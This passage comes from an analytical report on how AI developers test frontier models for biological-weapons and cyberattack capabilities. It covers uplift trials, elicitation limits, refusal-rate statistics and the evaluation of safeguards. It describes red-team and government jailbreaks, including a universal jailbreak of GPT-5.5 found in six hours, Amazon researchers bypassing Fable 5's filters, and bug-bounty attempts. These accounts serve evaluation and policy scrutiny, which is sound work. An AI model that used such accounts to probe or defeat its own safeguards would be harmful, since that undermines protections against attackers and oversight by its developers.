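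CB-2 also sets a high bar, because a model must be able to replace rare experts, not just help a capable team. In its system card for Mythos 5, an earlier 2026 model, Anthropic said that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but did not cross CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons in its safety policy, so verdicts before and after the change may not be comparable.

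Other laboratories set similar thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for meaningful help to novices with known threats and a "Critical" one for enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI measures the help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has a single level covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it by giving people with low to medium resources enough help to add severe expected harm. Unlike the other two companies, Google DeepMind did not set a separate threshold for novel weapons.

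Anthropic no longer tries to settle whether its strongest models have crossed CB-1. In May 2025 it could not rule out the equivalent threshold for Claude Opus 4 and released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). It now treats its most capable models as having CB-1 abilities, while saying that it is difficult to be fully confident either way. Adding safeguards when a model might be dangerous is more cautious than sending ships to sea without knowing whether they can stop modern missiles, as the Navy did, but it works only if the safeguards are effective.

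Anthropic has also moved away from strict yes-or-no verdicts. The policy it adopted in February 2026 puts more emphasis on the overall level of risk, according to *Section 2*, a reader's notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. But the CB-2 judgment still matters in practice, because it rests on a claim that the model lacks an ability.

### What each kind of evidence stands in for

No laboratory can test a model by having someone build a weapon with it. Evaluators use substitutes, much as the Navy uses surrogate missiles.

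| Evidence | What evaluators do | What it stands in for | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sets and automated tasks | Score the model's answers or designs | The knowledge and analysis a project needs | Laboratory work and users' mistakes |
| Expert red teams | Ask specialists to plan an attack with the model and rate its help | A capable attacker's planning | Whether the plan would work |
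| Uplift studies on paper | Measure how much better people plan with the model | The advantage the model gives | Hands-on skill |
| Laboratory trials | Have people do harmless experiments with or without the model | Carrying out the work | Obtaining materials and completing a whole weapons project |

Automated tests are easy to repeat, but the best models now do very well on them. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a set of virology questions that include images, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. It also scored above Anthropic's threshold of 0.80 on two long planning tasks.

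Tests related to novel weapons gave similar results. In one, Mythos 5.1 received scores for some genetic sequences without being told what the scores measured. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Evaluators compared it with 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. The model beat the 90th percentile of those people at prediction, and one of its eight attempts beat the best of them. Anthropic calls the test "necessary but insufficient" as an indicator, since designing a sequence is only an early part of a weapons project.

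A low score can be uninformative too. Mythos 5.1 did poorly on a test of designing DNA orders that would get past suppliers' safety screening, meeting all the criteria for only 1 of 10 pathogens. But the automatic grader could reject approaches that might work and accept designs that would not, so the result offers little reassurance. Anthropic intends to drop the test.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

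The best public evidence on whether people can turn a model's knowledge into laboratory skill comes from an experiment in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

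The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy. They had a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI models, but no protocols and no human guidance. The staff who graded the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

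The main measure was whether a participant finished three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four participants with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) finished all three.

Too few people finished in either group for that result to show that the models were useless. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6. If AI had doubled the odds of success, lifting the rate from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the difference.

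Other measures suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the group with AI, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 80 and 63 percent, and the difference was significant. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The researchers combined the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

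So a modest benefit is likely and a very large one is unlikely, at least for these people and models. Researchers and outside forecasters had expected much more. The researchers planned the trial assuming that 40 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, against 19 percent of the others. The forecasters predicted 27 percent for the AI group and 12 percent for the others. The models' high scores on question sets were a poor guide to what novices could do with them in a laboratory.

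How people used the models may partly explain the result. About 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for assembling DNA, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better.

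But people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed much. Hong and colleagues suggest that using the models well may take more skill than the participants had. Their trial may therefore understate what practiced users could achieve.

The trial's limits matter more now than when it took place, because it used models from mid-2025, which are much weaker than those of late 2026. It also tested only novices, supplied them with a laboratory and materials, and split the work into separate exercises. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and the trial gives almost no evidence about trained specialists working with a newer model.

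### Three judgments in ten weeks

Anthropic judged in September that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2. Because the model did so well on automated tests, the argument depended mainly on people who had worked with it. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, also highlights this dependence on labor-intensive human evaluations.

Expert red teams rated the model's help on a scale from 0 to 4. A 0 meant it offered nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, and a 4 meant it offered rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading specialist. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Claude model a 4.

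Anthropic named four weaknesses that it considered disqualifying:

- The model recombined published ideas well but rarely produced new ones, and it kept returning to the same design.
- It accepted whatever framing the user supplied and offered overoptimistic plans until someone challenged them.
- It sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found.
- It gave guesses as if they were firm figures and wrote plans that ignored limits on space or staff.

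These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a leading specialist, but weaker reasons to think it could not help one, because an expert can catch such errors. The red teams found that users who knew how to challenge the model corrected its mistakes, while users who didn't carried them into their plans.

A planning exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two specialized in plant disease, and the other three were generalists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. The firm that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise,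 and Anthropic agreed.

That finding is uncomfortably close to the substitution that CB-2 describes, but it is not conclusive. There were only five teams, all of them had the model, and specialists in plant disease are not necessarily world-leading experts. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model, but people often misjudge what they would have done otherwise. Including a few teams without the model would have made the exercise more informative.

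Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks later. Its *System Card* (2026) for that model treats it as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2, because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the tests and did not improve on "several of the weaknesses" that had ruled out CB-2 for its predecessor. The wording leaves open whether it improved on the others. Anthropic still gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5.1 but not for Opus 5.

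Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), it is the same underlying model as the publicly available Fable 5.2, which has stronger biology safeguards. Anthropic again judged that CB-2 had not been reached. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results of another planning exercise, which had two scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare-earth elements. No plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analyzing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work that was only superficially relevant.

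The exercise also showed a large gain in speed. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. A model can save a lot of time without supplying rare insight, so these figures are consistent with the verdict. But a faster team can also try more ideas, which could partly make up for a lack of insight.

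Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these system cards in detail, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had probably not crossed the threshold, but objected that Anthropic had not made clear what higher score would have changed its mind. This is a serious problem because evaluators who decide what a result means after seeing it can explain away each improvement, even if they are honest and careful. The Army at least set a numerical standard for the Sergeant York before its mock battles, although a weak one.

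### When a failed test is reassuring

Testers can miss an ability that a model has. Getting a model to perform at its best, called elicitation, requires good instructions, suitable software tools, enough time and skilled users. Weak elicitation is a likely cause of false reassurance, because a capable model that is used badly can score as low as a model that lacks the ability.

Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a dangerous ability. If their test would reveal the ability 90 percent of the time and never gives a false alarm, a negative result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If the test would reveal it only half the time, a negative result lowers the chance only to about 11 percent. Evaluators rarely know how sensitive their tests are, so they cannot easily tell which case applies.

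A model trained to refuse dangerous requests may score badly on tests of dangerous abilities because it declines to answer. Anthropic therefore ran many of its tests on a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5.1 without that training. Even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. It was also an earlier version of the model, and Anthropic suspected its weaknesses were somewhat worse than the released model's. Anthropic said this modestly reduced its confidence, but it had seen similar weaknesses in the final model.

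Pairing biologists with AI experts was sensible. Better instructions and software only partly corrected the model's faults, and gaps in its ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. This is stronger evidence of a real limit than a single low score would be. In the Mythos 5.2 exercise, however, teams also had trouble with the surrounding products and tools. Better tools could remove some of those obstacles without any change to the model.

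If testers have done a good job of drawing out a model's abilities, its failure on an easy task can support a claim about a harder one. If a project requires a certain analysis and the model cannot do it, the model cannot complete the project alone. The inference is much weaker when a person is involved, because the person may be able to do the missing part. Tests with novices therefore do not set an upper limit on how much a model could help a specialist. A model that fails to guide a novice through basic laboratory work might still be valuable to a scientist who learned that work years ago and needs help in an unfamiliar field.

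Passing an easy task doesn't show that a model can do a harder one. Claude models now pass most of the automated tests, so those tests can rule out few dangerous abilities, and Anthropic has to rely on harder and more subjective tests.

### From one model to its successor

Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies such as uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier, since the results are unlikely to change its assessment. This is reasonable when a new model is weaker than its predecessor across the relevant tests, but riskier when it is slightly stronger, because the judgment about the predecessor may already have been close. The judgment about Mythos 5 was close, and Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as a modest improvement on it.

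Several modest improvements can add up to a large one, so evaluators should compare each model with the threshold as well as with the model before it. They also need to repeat full human studies from time to time, even if no single release seems to require one.

Mowshowitz is more concerned about a sudden jump in ability. He expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses in these models, and he doubts that Anthropic's methods will give advance warning. Steady progress could produce such a jump if, for example, a project has ten independent steps and fails when any one of them fails.

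| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

An evaluator who recorded only completed projects would see almost nothing at 70 percent and a serious danger at 90. Recording each step would reveal the progress much earlier. Hong and colleagues recorded each step in the laboratory and found signs that AI helped people advance, even though it did not raise the number who finished.

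Step-by-step records would work less well if a new tool or method improved many steps at once. A model that a laboratory had already released could then become much more useful to an attacker. The laboratory would therefore need to repeat its tests when the tools change, as well as when it trains a new model.

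## Cyberattack: widening access to AI models

Anthropic argued in 2026 that its models still lacked the most dangerous abilities in biology. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can make that argument about cyberattack, because their best models find unknown flaws in software and write exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in. The case for releasing such a model therefore depends on who gets access and on the safeguards against misuse (refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring). Both companies reserved the full abilities for selected defenders and gave everyone else restricted versions. To support general release, the companies had fairly strong evidence that their safeguards would stop casual attackers, but much weaker evidence that they would stop skilled, persistent ones.

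OpenAI had released GPT-2, a model that wrote plausible text, in stages in 2019. It feared misuse, so it published increasingly large versions over several months. The full model came out that November after the feared harms had not appeared, probably in part because alternatives already existed, according to The Decoder. In 2026, releases were staged mostly by user instead of by model size.

### Who got access first

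Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes a program that gave the model to launch partners such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely" (quoted in Willison, 2026), and wanted defenders to fix the flaws before that happened.

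A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced expanded access for a much larger group of thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Individuals could qualify through an automated identity check. People who accepted further checks could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less security work. It went first to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves."

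*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the three levels of access OpenAI had by May. Anyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got fewer refusals when they analyzed malware or checked that a repair worked. A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure could use GPT-5.5-Cyber for jobs such as penetration testing, in which defenders attack a system with its owner's permission. OpenAI also required users of its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing. This was sensible because checking a customer's identity achieves little if a thief can take over the account. But OpenAI can't tell from a secure account what the customer will do with the model.

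The table shows how the companies divided access to their main 2026 models.

| Date | General public | Selected users with fewer restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| April | No access to Claude Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview, for Project Glasswing |
| April–May | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Claude Fable 5 | Mythos 5, for organizations that already had Mythos Preview |
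| September | GPT-6 Astra | Advanced cyber work with Astra, for a few testers and later for OpenAI's Daybreak Blue program |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organizations |

Anthropic has since moved closer to OpenAI's approach. Security teams can now apply to use its less restricted models through a Cyber Verification Program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Google also has a separate access tier for its most cyber-capable configurations, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

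The restricted stage gave defenders time to repair software and let the companies see how professionals used the models. But it provided little evidence about what would happen after a general release, because vetted security teams have no reason to attack the safeguards. A good torpedo test in quiet water likewise provides little evidence about harder conditions. The evidence for general release had to come from people trying to get past the safeguards.

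### The evidence for general release

In April, OpenAI said its current safeguards reduced the risk enough for broad release of its existing models, and that versions of those safeguards should be sufficient for the more powerful models coming soon. The announcement included no test results to support either claim. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month.

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a method of getting past its safeguards that works across a whole class of harmful requests. The Decoder reported that the jailbreak took them six hours to develop and worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked when the model carried out tasks over many steps, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI updated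 the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. OpenAI's prediction in April therefore had poor support.

Anthropic published more evidence when it opened Fable 5 to the public on June 9. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has filters, called classifiers, that flag dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks when nobody tried to evade the filters. An outside partner then sent individual harmful requests, some using techniques from a set of 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and the model complied with none of the requests. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults, spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

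In a brief first test of Fable 5, AISI made progress toward a universal jailbreak. Anthropic disclosed this and released the model anyway. It said that preventing every universal jailbreak was probably impossible, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone used them at scale. To help detect them, it began storing all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days. This plan is reasonable against an attacker who needs many attempts or wants to run a large campaign, but it offers less protection against one who needs a single exploit for a valuable target.

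On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, its highest level of cyber capability. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the protections. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI released the model broadly on September 3, with limits on advanced cyber work.

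The security-testing company Irregular also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, on tests with real software and hardware, Astra had success rates of 63 percent on easy challenges, 30 percent on medium ones and 39 percent on hard ones. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored between 14 and 17 percent in each group. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges. These results measure what Astra can do for someone with full access, and therefore how much the safeguards have to hold back.

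### What a safeguard test measures

A safeguard test measures how often a particular kind of attacker gets forbidden help with a given amount of effort. A refusal rate means little without a description of the attacker and the safeguards that were switched on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the filters used in the public product, so the full system should be harder to defeat than the model was in those tests.

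The simplest kind of test uses a fixed list of prompts. It is easy to repeat and shows whether an old weakness has returned, but the prompts don't change in response to the model's answers, as a real attacker's can. Developers can also train a model against known techniques, so its resistance to 30 public jailbreaks may be weak evidence that it would resist a new one. OpenAI partly dealt with this problem by taking half of its fixed prompts from an attacking AI model that it had not used to train Astra.

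OpenAI also tested its models against attackers that adapt over several turns of a conversation. It counted the defense as successful only if the model gave no unsafe help in any attempt, and it measured how this result changed as the number of attempts grew. Astra did better than earlier models on this test, which comes much closer to the real problem.

An attacker who makes more attempts is more likely to get through, just as a larger salvo of missiles is more likely to hit a ship. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes n attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − rⁿ. The table shows this probability for several refusal rates. The first two are the rates OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra on its cyber jailbreak tests.

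| Refused per attempt | Gets through in 1 attempt | In 10 attempts | In 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 41% | Over 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 91.5% | 8.5% | 59% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

On these assumptions, the improvement from 59 to 91.5 percent would stop most people who try once but almost nobody who tries 100 times. But real attempts are not independent. An attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than the table shows, and one whose account OpenAI suspends after a few suspicious requests will do worse. A serious cyberattack also takes many steps, and a filter could stop any of them.

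A universal jailbreak removes that last advantage because the same method gets every step through, like the fault in a ship's combat system that blocks every launch at once. A universal jailbreak also weakens the distinction between skilled and unskilled attackers, because a beginner can copy a method that an expert publishes. A safeguard that beginners cannot defeat on their own may therefore protect against them only until an expert shares a method that works.

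The refusal rate also doesn't measure how often the filters block harmless requests, and a filter that blocked everything would be perfectly safe but useless. Anthropic said that fewer than 5 percent of sessions with Fable 5 triggered its filters, but it had deliberately set them to catch some harmless requests, and security professionals are more likely than most customers to make requests that look dangerous.

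### Results by attacker skill

The next table lists the main published results on cyber safeguards. The models, tests and definitions of success differ, so the table does not rank the companies.

| Model | Attacker | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Scripted requests, some with public jailbreaks | One request at a time | None answered |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Not stated | 59% refused |
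| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests | Not stated | 91.5% refused |
| Fable 5 | Bug bounty participants | Over 1,000 hours in total | No universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5 | AISI's experts | A brief first test | Progress toward a universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI's experts | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours of bug bounty testing is less reassuring than it sounds. If participants find such jailbreaks at a steady average rate, the result is statistically compatible with one about every 330 hours. Ten people working full time would put in that many hours in less than a week, and a criminal group or a government could easily pay for that. The calculation also assumes that every hour is equally productive, but an expert gets much more done in an hour than a beginner, and the announcement did not give the participants' skill levels.

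The six hours AISI spent on GPT-5.5 is the most informative figure in the table, because it shows how much work a known type of attacker needed. Laboratories could publish the same figure for every major release. If skilled testers needed six hours for one model and 600 for the next, readers would learn far more about the improvement than they do from a refusal rate on a private list of prompts.

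### Recalling Fable 5

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the U.S. government imposed export controls on it and on Mythos 5. Officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, so it called the jailbreak minor. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*, the company objected that recalling models over such a finding would "essentially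 halt all new model deployments" if officials did so across the industry.

Anthropic was right to compare the jailbreak with what people could already do, because a bypass adds little danger if it only unlocks help that another model gives without one. But 1,000 hours of testing had settled little, since outside researchers found a small new gap almost immediately.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The 99 percent figure is good evidence that the filter worked against that technique, but little evidence that it would work against a new one. Anthropic reported that the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered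 them extraordinarily strong.

After the recall, Anthropic and several partners began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is. It would be based on how much the jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. Such a scale would have helped in June, when the company and the government had no agreed way to tell a minor gap from an emergency.

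### The November pause

Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models in the fall of 2026 because it was not satisfied with its filters. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the pause on November 30. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The pause delayed some product launches. Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

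The pause applied to new models, not those the public already had. That distinction makes sense if the new models are more capable, because a failure of the same filter could then do more harm. A jailbreak that works once in 1,000 attempts may be tolerable when it yields help that a competent programmer could provide, but not when it yields an attack on a well-protected operating system. Good results for Fable 5's filters therefore don't automatically support using them on its successor, even if they block the same share of requests.

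Anthropic could have made its existing filters stricter instead, as it did in June, and accepted more complaints from customers. But stricter settings mostly help with requests that look suspicious, and a skilled attacker tries to make requests look harmless. Waiting for better filters would probably help more, though it is more expensive.

Anthropic's decision to hold back its new models before customers depended on them compares well with most of the weapons programs. The Missile Defense Agency also stopped deliveries of a faulty kill vehicle until it passed a test, but it had already put ten in silos. However, Anthropic sets the standard and decides when it has met it, so outsiders can judge the eventual release only if the company publishes which attacks the improved filters withstood, who carried them out and how long the filters held.

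### Kimi K3.1 Pro and published weights

The Chinese company Moonshot tried a different kind of protection with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The model's predecessor had scored 33 percent.

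Moonshot's method has an advantage over filters, because a jailbreak can get past a filter but cannot unlock knowledge that a model never learned. But its effect was limited. The model still passed most of the test, and its improvement over its predecessor was about five times as large as the reduction. This is probably because much of the skill comes from general programming ability. Anthropic gave that explanation for Mythos Preview, calling its strength in security a direct result of its ability to understand and modify complex software. Removing attack manuals leaves that ability in place, and ordinary programmers would have little use for a model without it.

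Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, as Raschka (2026) notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model on their own machines, without an account or the company's filters and monitoring. They can also train it further, which could weaken its refusals or teach it some of the material Moonshot left out.

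Nobody can recall published weights. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every customer because customers reached it through services that could refuse their requests. Moonshot can take down its download page and release a corrected version, but copies people have already saved will keep working. Moonshot also can't locate all of those copies, whereas the Navy always knew where its torpedo interceptors were, even though it needed years to remove them from five carriers.

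Publishing a model's weights therefore requires stronger evidence than hosting the same model. A company that hosts a model can start with imperfect safeguards and repair them when it sees misuse, but one that publishes the weights has to judge in advance what people will be able to do with the model after years of further training and with tools that do not exist yet. A hacking score of 81 percent on the day of release is at best an estimate of what the model can do at that time.

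Publishing weights still helps defenders, who can examine the model and use it on confidential code without sending that code to a company, and nobody can cut off their access. A published model may also add little danger if it is far weaker than others. AISI and CAISI found in a joint preliminary assessment that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. But an attacker may get more from a weaker model with no working safeguards than from a stronger one that keeps refusing.

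### The cost of waiting

Holding a model back also leaves software flaws unrepaired. Defenders need to work faster because the same models help attackers work faster. The Hacker News (2026) reported Anthropic's finding that a Mythos-class model could turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit in hours, and sometimes minutes, instead of weeks. Organizations often take longer than that to install a repair. If attackers have such a model and defenders do not, publishing the repair can put users at risk by showing attackers where the flaw is.

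Restricted access solves part of this problem, since the makers of widely used software can repair flaws for everyone who uses it. But a program for a few dozen organizations leaves out most hospitals, small companies and volunteer programmers, who also have systems to defend. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted Anthropic's program, which covered roughly 40 organizations, with OpenAI's broader one. OpenAI's approach reaches more defenders, but each additional account gives an attacker another chance to pass the checks or steal a login. The better choice depends on how reliable the checks are, and the companies have published much less about that than about jailbreaks.

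Rivals can also shorten any advantage from waiting. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, published in May, the security researcher Schneier (2026) cited AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 was comparable to Claude Mythos and noted that GPT-5.5 was generally available. OpenAI had released it about two weeks after Anthropic announced the restricted Mythos Preview. Schneier also cited an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that did just as well with more help from its user.

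This weakens the case for a long delay by one company, but delay can still be useful. Even two weeks let Anthropic's partners start repairing flaws in software that billions of people use. Releasing a model can also still do harm after a rival has released one, especially if the rival's safeguards work and the new model's do not. The argument that others will release anyway is strongest when an equally capable model is already available without effective safeguards, which a laboratory can check by testing the rival model.

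Sudden interruptions do harm as well. The June order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders it was meant for, and the first American organizations waited two weeks for approval to use it again. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, a legal expert said the suspension might make companies less willing to cooperate with government testing. That would be a serious loss, because government testers had produced some of the most useful evidence about how well the safeguards withstand experts.

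## When an easy test supports a harder use

Safeguards on AI models stopped casual attackers in tests, and many of the weapons did well in their easier tests. Whether such a result supports a harder use depends on the bridging argument, which connects the test to that use. The table lists the six kinds that officials and companies mainly relied on, what must be true for each to hold, and one case that supports it and one that refutes or weakens it.

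| Bridging argument | What must be true | Supporting case | Case against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven components | The new use makes the same demands on the parts, and the parts work together | None clearly | Sergeant York's radar |
| Improvement on the old system | The new system is better in every important threat class, and better is good enough | Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq | Sergeant York compared with the Vulcan |
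| Accredited model | Engineers checked the model against live data from similar conditions | F-35 simulator, within its checked range | Ship defense against multi-stage missiles |
| Combat experience | Future attacks resemble past ones, and someone counted the results reliably | Patriot against short-range missiles in 2003 | Patriot in Ukraine after Russia modified its missiles |
| Urgency | The threat is present, nothing better is available, and users know the limits | Patriot's dispatch to Saudi Arabia in 1990 | The anti-torpedo torpedo |
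| Failure on an easier task | The harder task requires the easier one, and testers drew out the model's full ability | Anthropic's judgment on novel biological weapons, tentatively | Novices' laboratory results as evidence about specialists |

### Proven parts and better versions

The Sergeant York's radar had worked well in a fighter, but there it never had to find a hovering helicopter from the ground. The Navy made a similar mistake with Pioneer, a small reconnaissance drone. Israeli forces had flown its predecessors successfully over land in the Middle East, so the Navy bought Pioneer without testing it, according to GAO (1990). At sea, engines failed, a ship's radio interfered with the controls, and the drones were hard to land on a ship. The Navy crashed 14 of them in maritime operations and had to redesign almost the whole system.

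The Pentagon planned to do most of the early operational testing of its next drone in the Arizona desert, although it expected to use the aircraft over forests and mountains. It told GAO that the risk was inherently low because the design was not new, but Pioneer's design had not been new either.

Some engineering standards are much stricter. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) describe an international standard for safety-related electronics that accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They consider this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The old evidence is still relevant after a change, but it is weaker, and it is hard to say by how much.

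They also examine what can justify claiming that a new version is no worse than the old one. Removing a known fault is a good reason, though repairs sometimes introduce new faults. Adding an independent safety monitor is a stronger reason, because it should only reduce the situations in which the system fails. Patriot's software upgrade had no such protection, and it improved performance against some threats but reduced it against others.

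Testers can check for this by comparing the old and new versions in each condition. DOT&E did so with an upgrade to the Navy's submarine sonar, using laboratory trials as well as sea trials, and found that the new software was better in all operating conditions. But a system that outperforms its predecessor in every condition can still have serious faults. The office's fiscal 2015 list of tests that revealed significant problems includes a test of the same sonar system.

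### Models, combat and urgency

An accredited model can support a harder use if live data cover the features that make the use harder. The F-35 simulator met this condition fairly well for the aircraft itself, because flights had measured how its sensors performed. Ship defense was a weaker case. DOT&E's *FY 2013 Annual Report* (2014) said simulations had failed to reproduce the results of many live tests on the unmanned ship. Those failures give the Navy less reason to trust the simulations for attacks it cannot stage.

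Combat experience mostly supports more of the same use. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021) calculated how much future operation a safe record can justify for self-driving vehicles. If engineers start out about 90 percent sure that the driving system has no dangerous design fault, a period without a mishap gives them roughly 95 percent confidence in a further period about five times as long. If they start only 50 percent sure, the same record supports a further period only a fifth as long.

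Airliner certification follows similar reasoning, according to *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). About 1,000 test flights cannot show that an aircraft type will be safe for tens of millions of flights, but they can support the first six months of service with a small fleet. That experience can then support the next six months with a larger fleet.

The calculation assumes that the vehicles keep making the same kinds of trips in the same environments. An enemy can break that assumption by changing its weapons or tactics, as Russia did in Ukraine. Years of success against one kind of missile can therefore justify buying more interceptors for that kind, but they provide much less support for using them against another.

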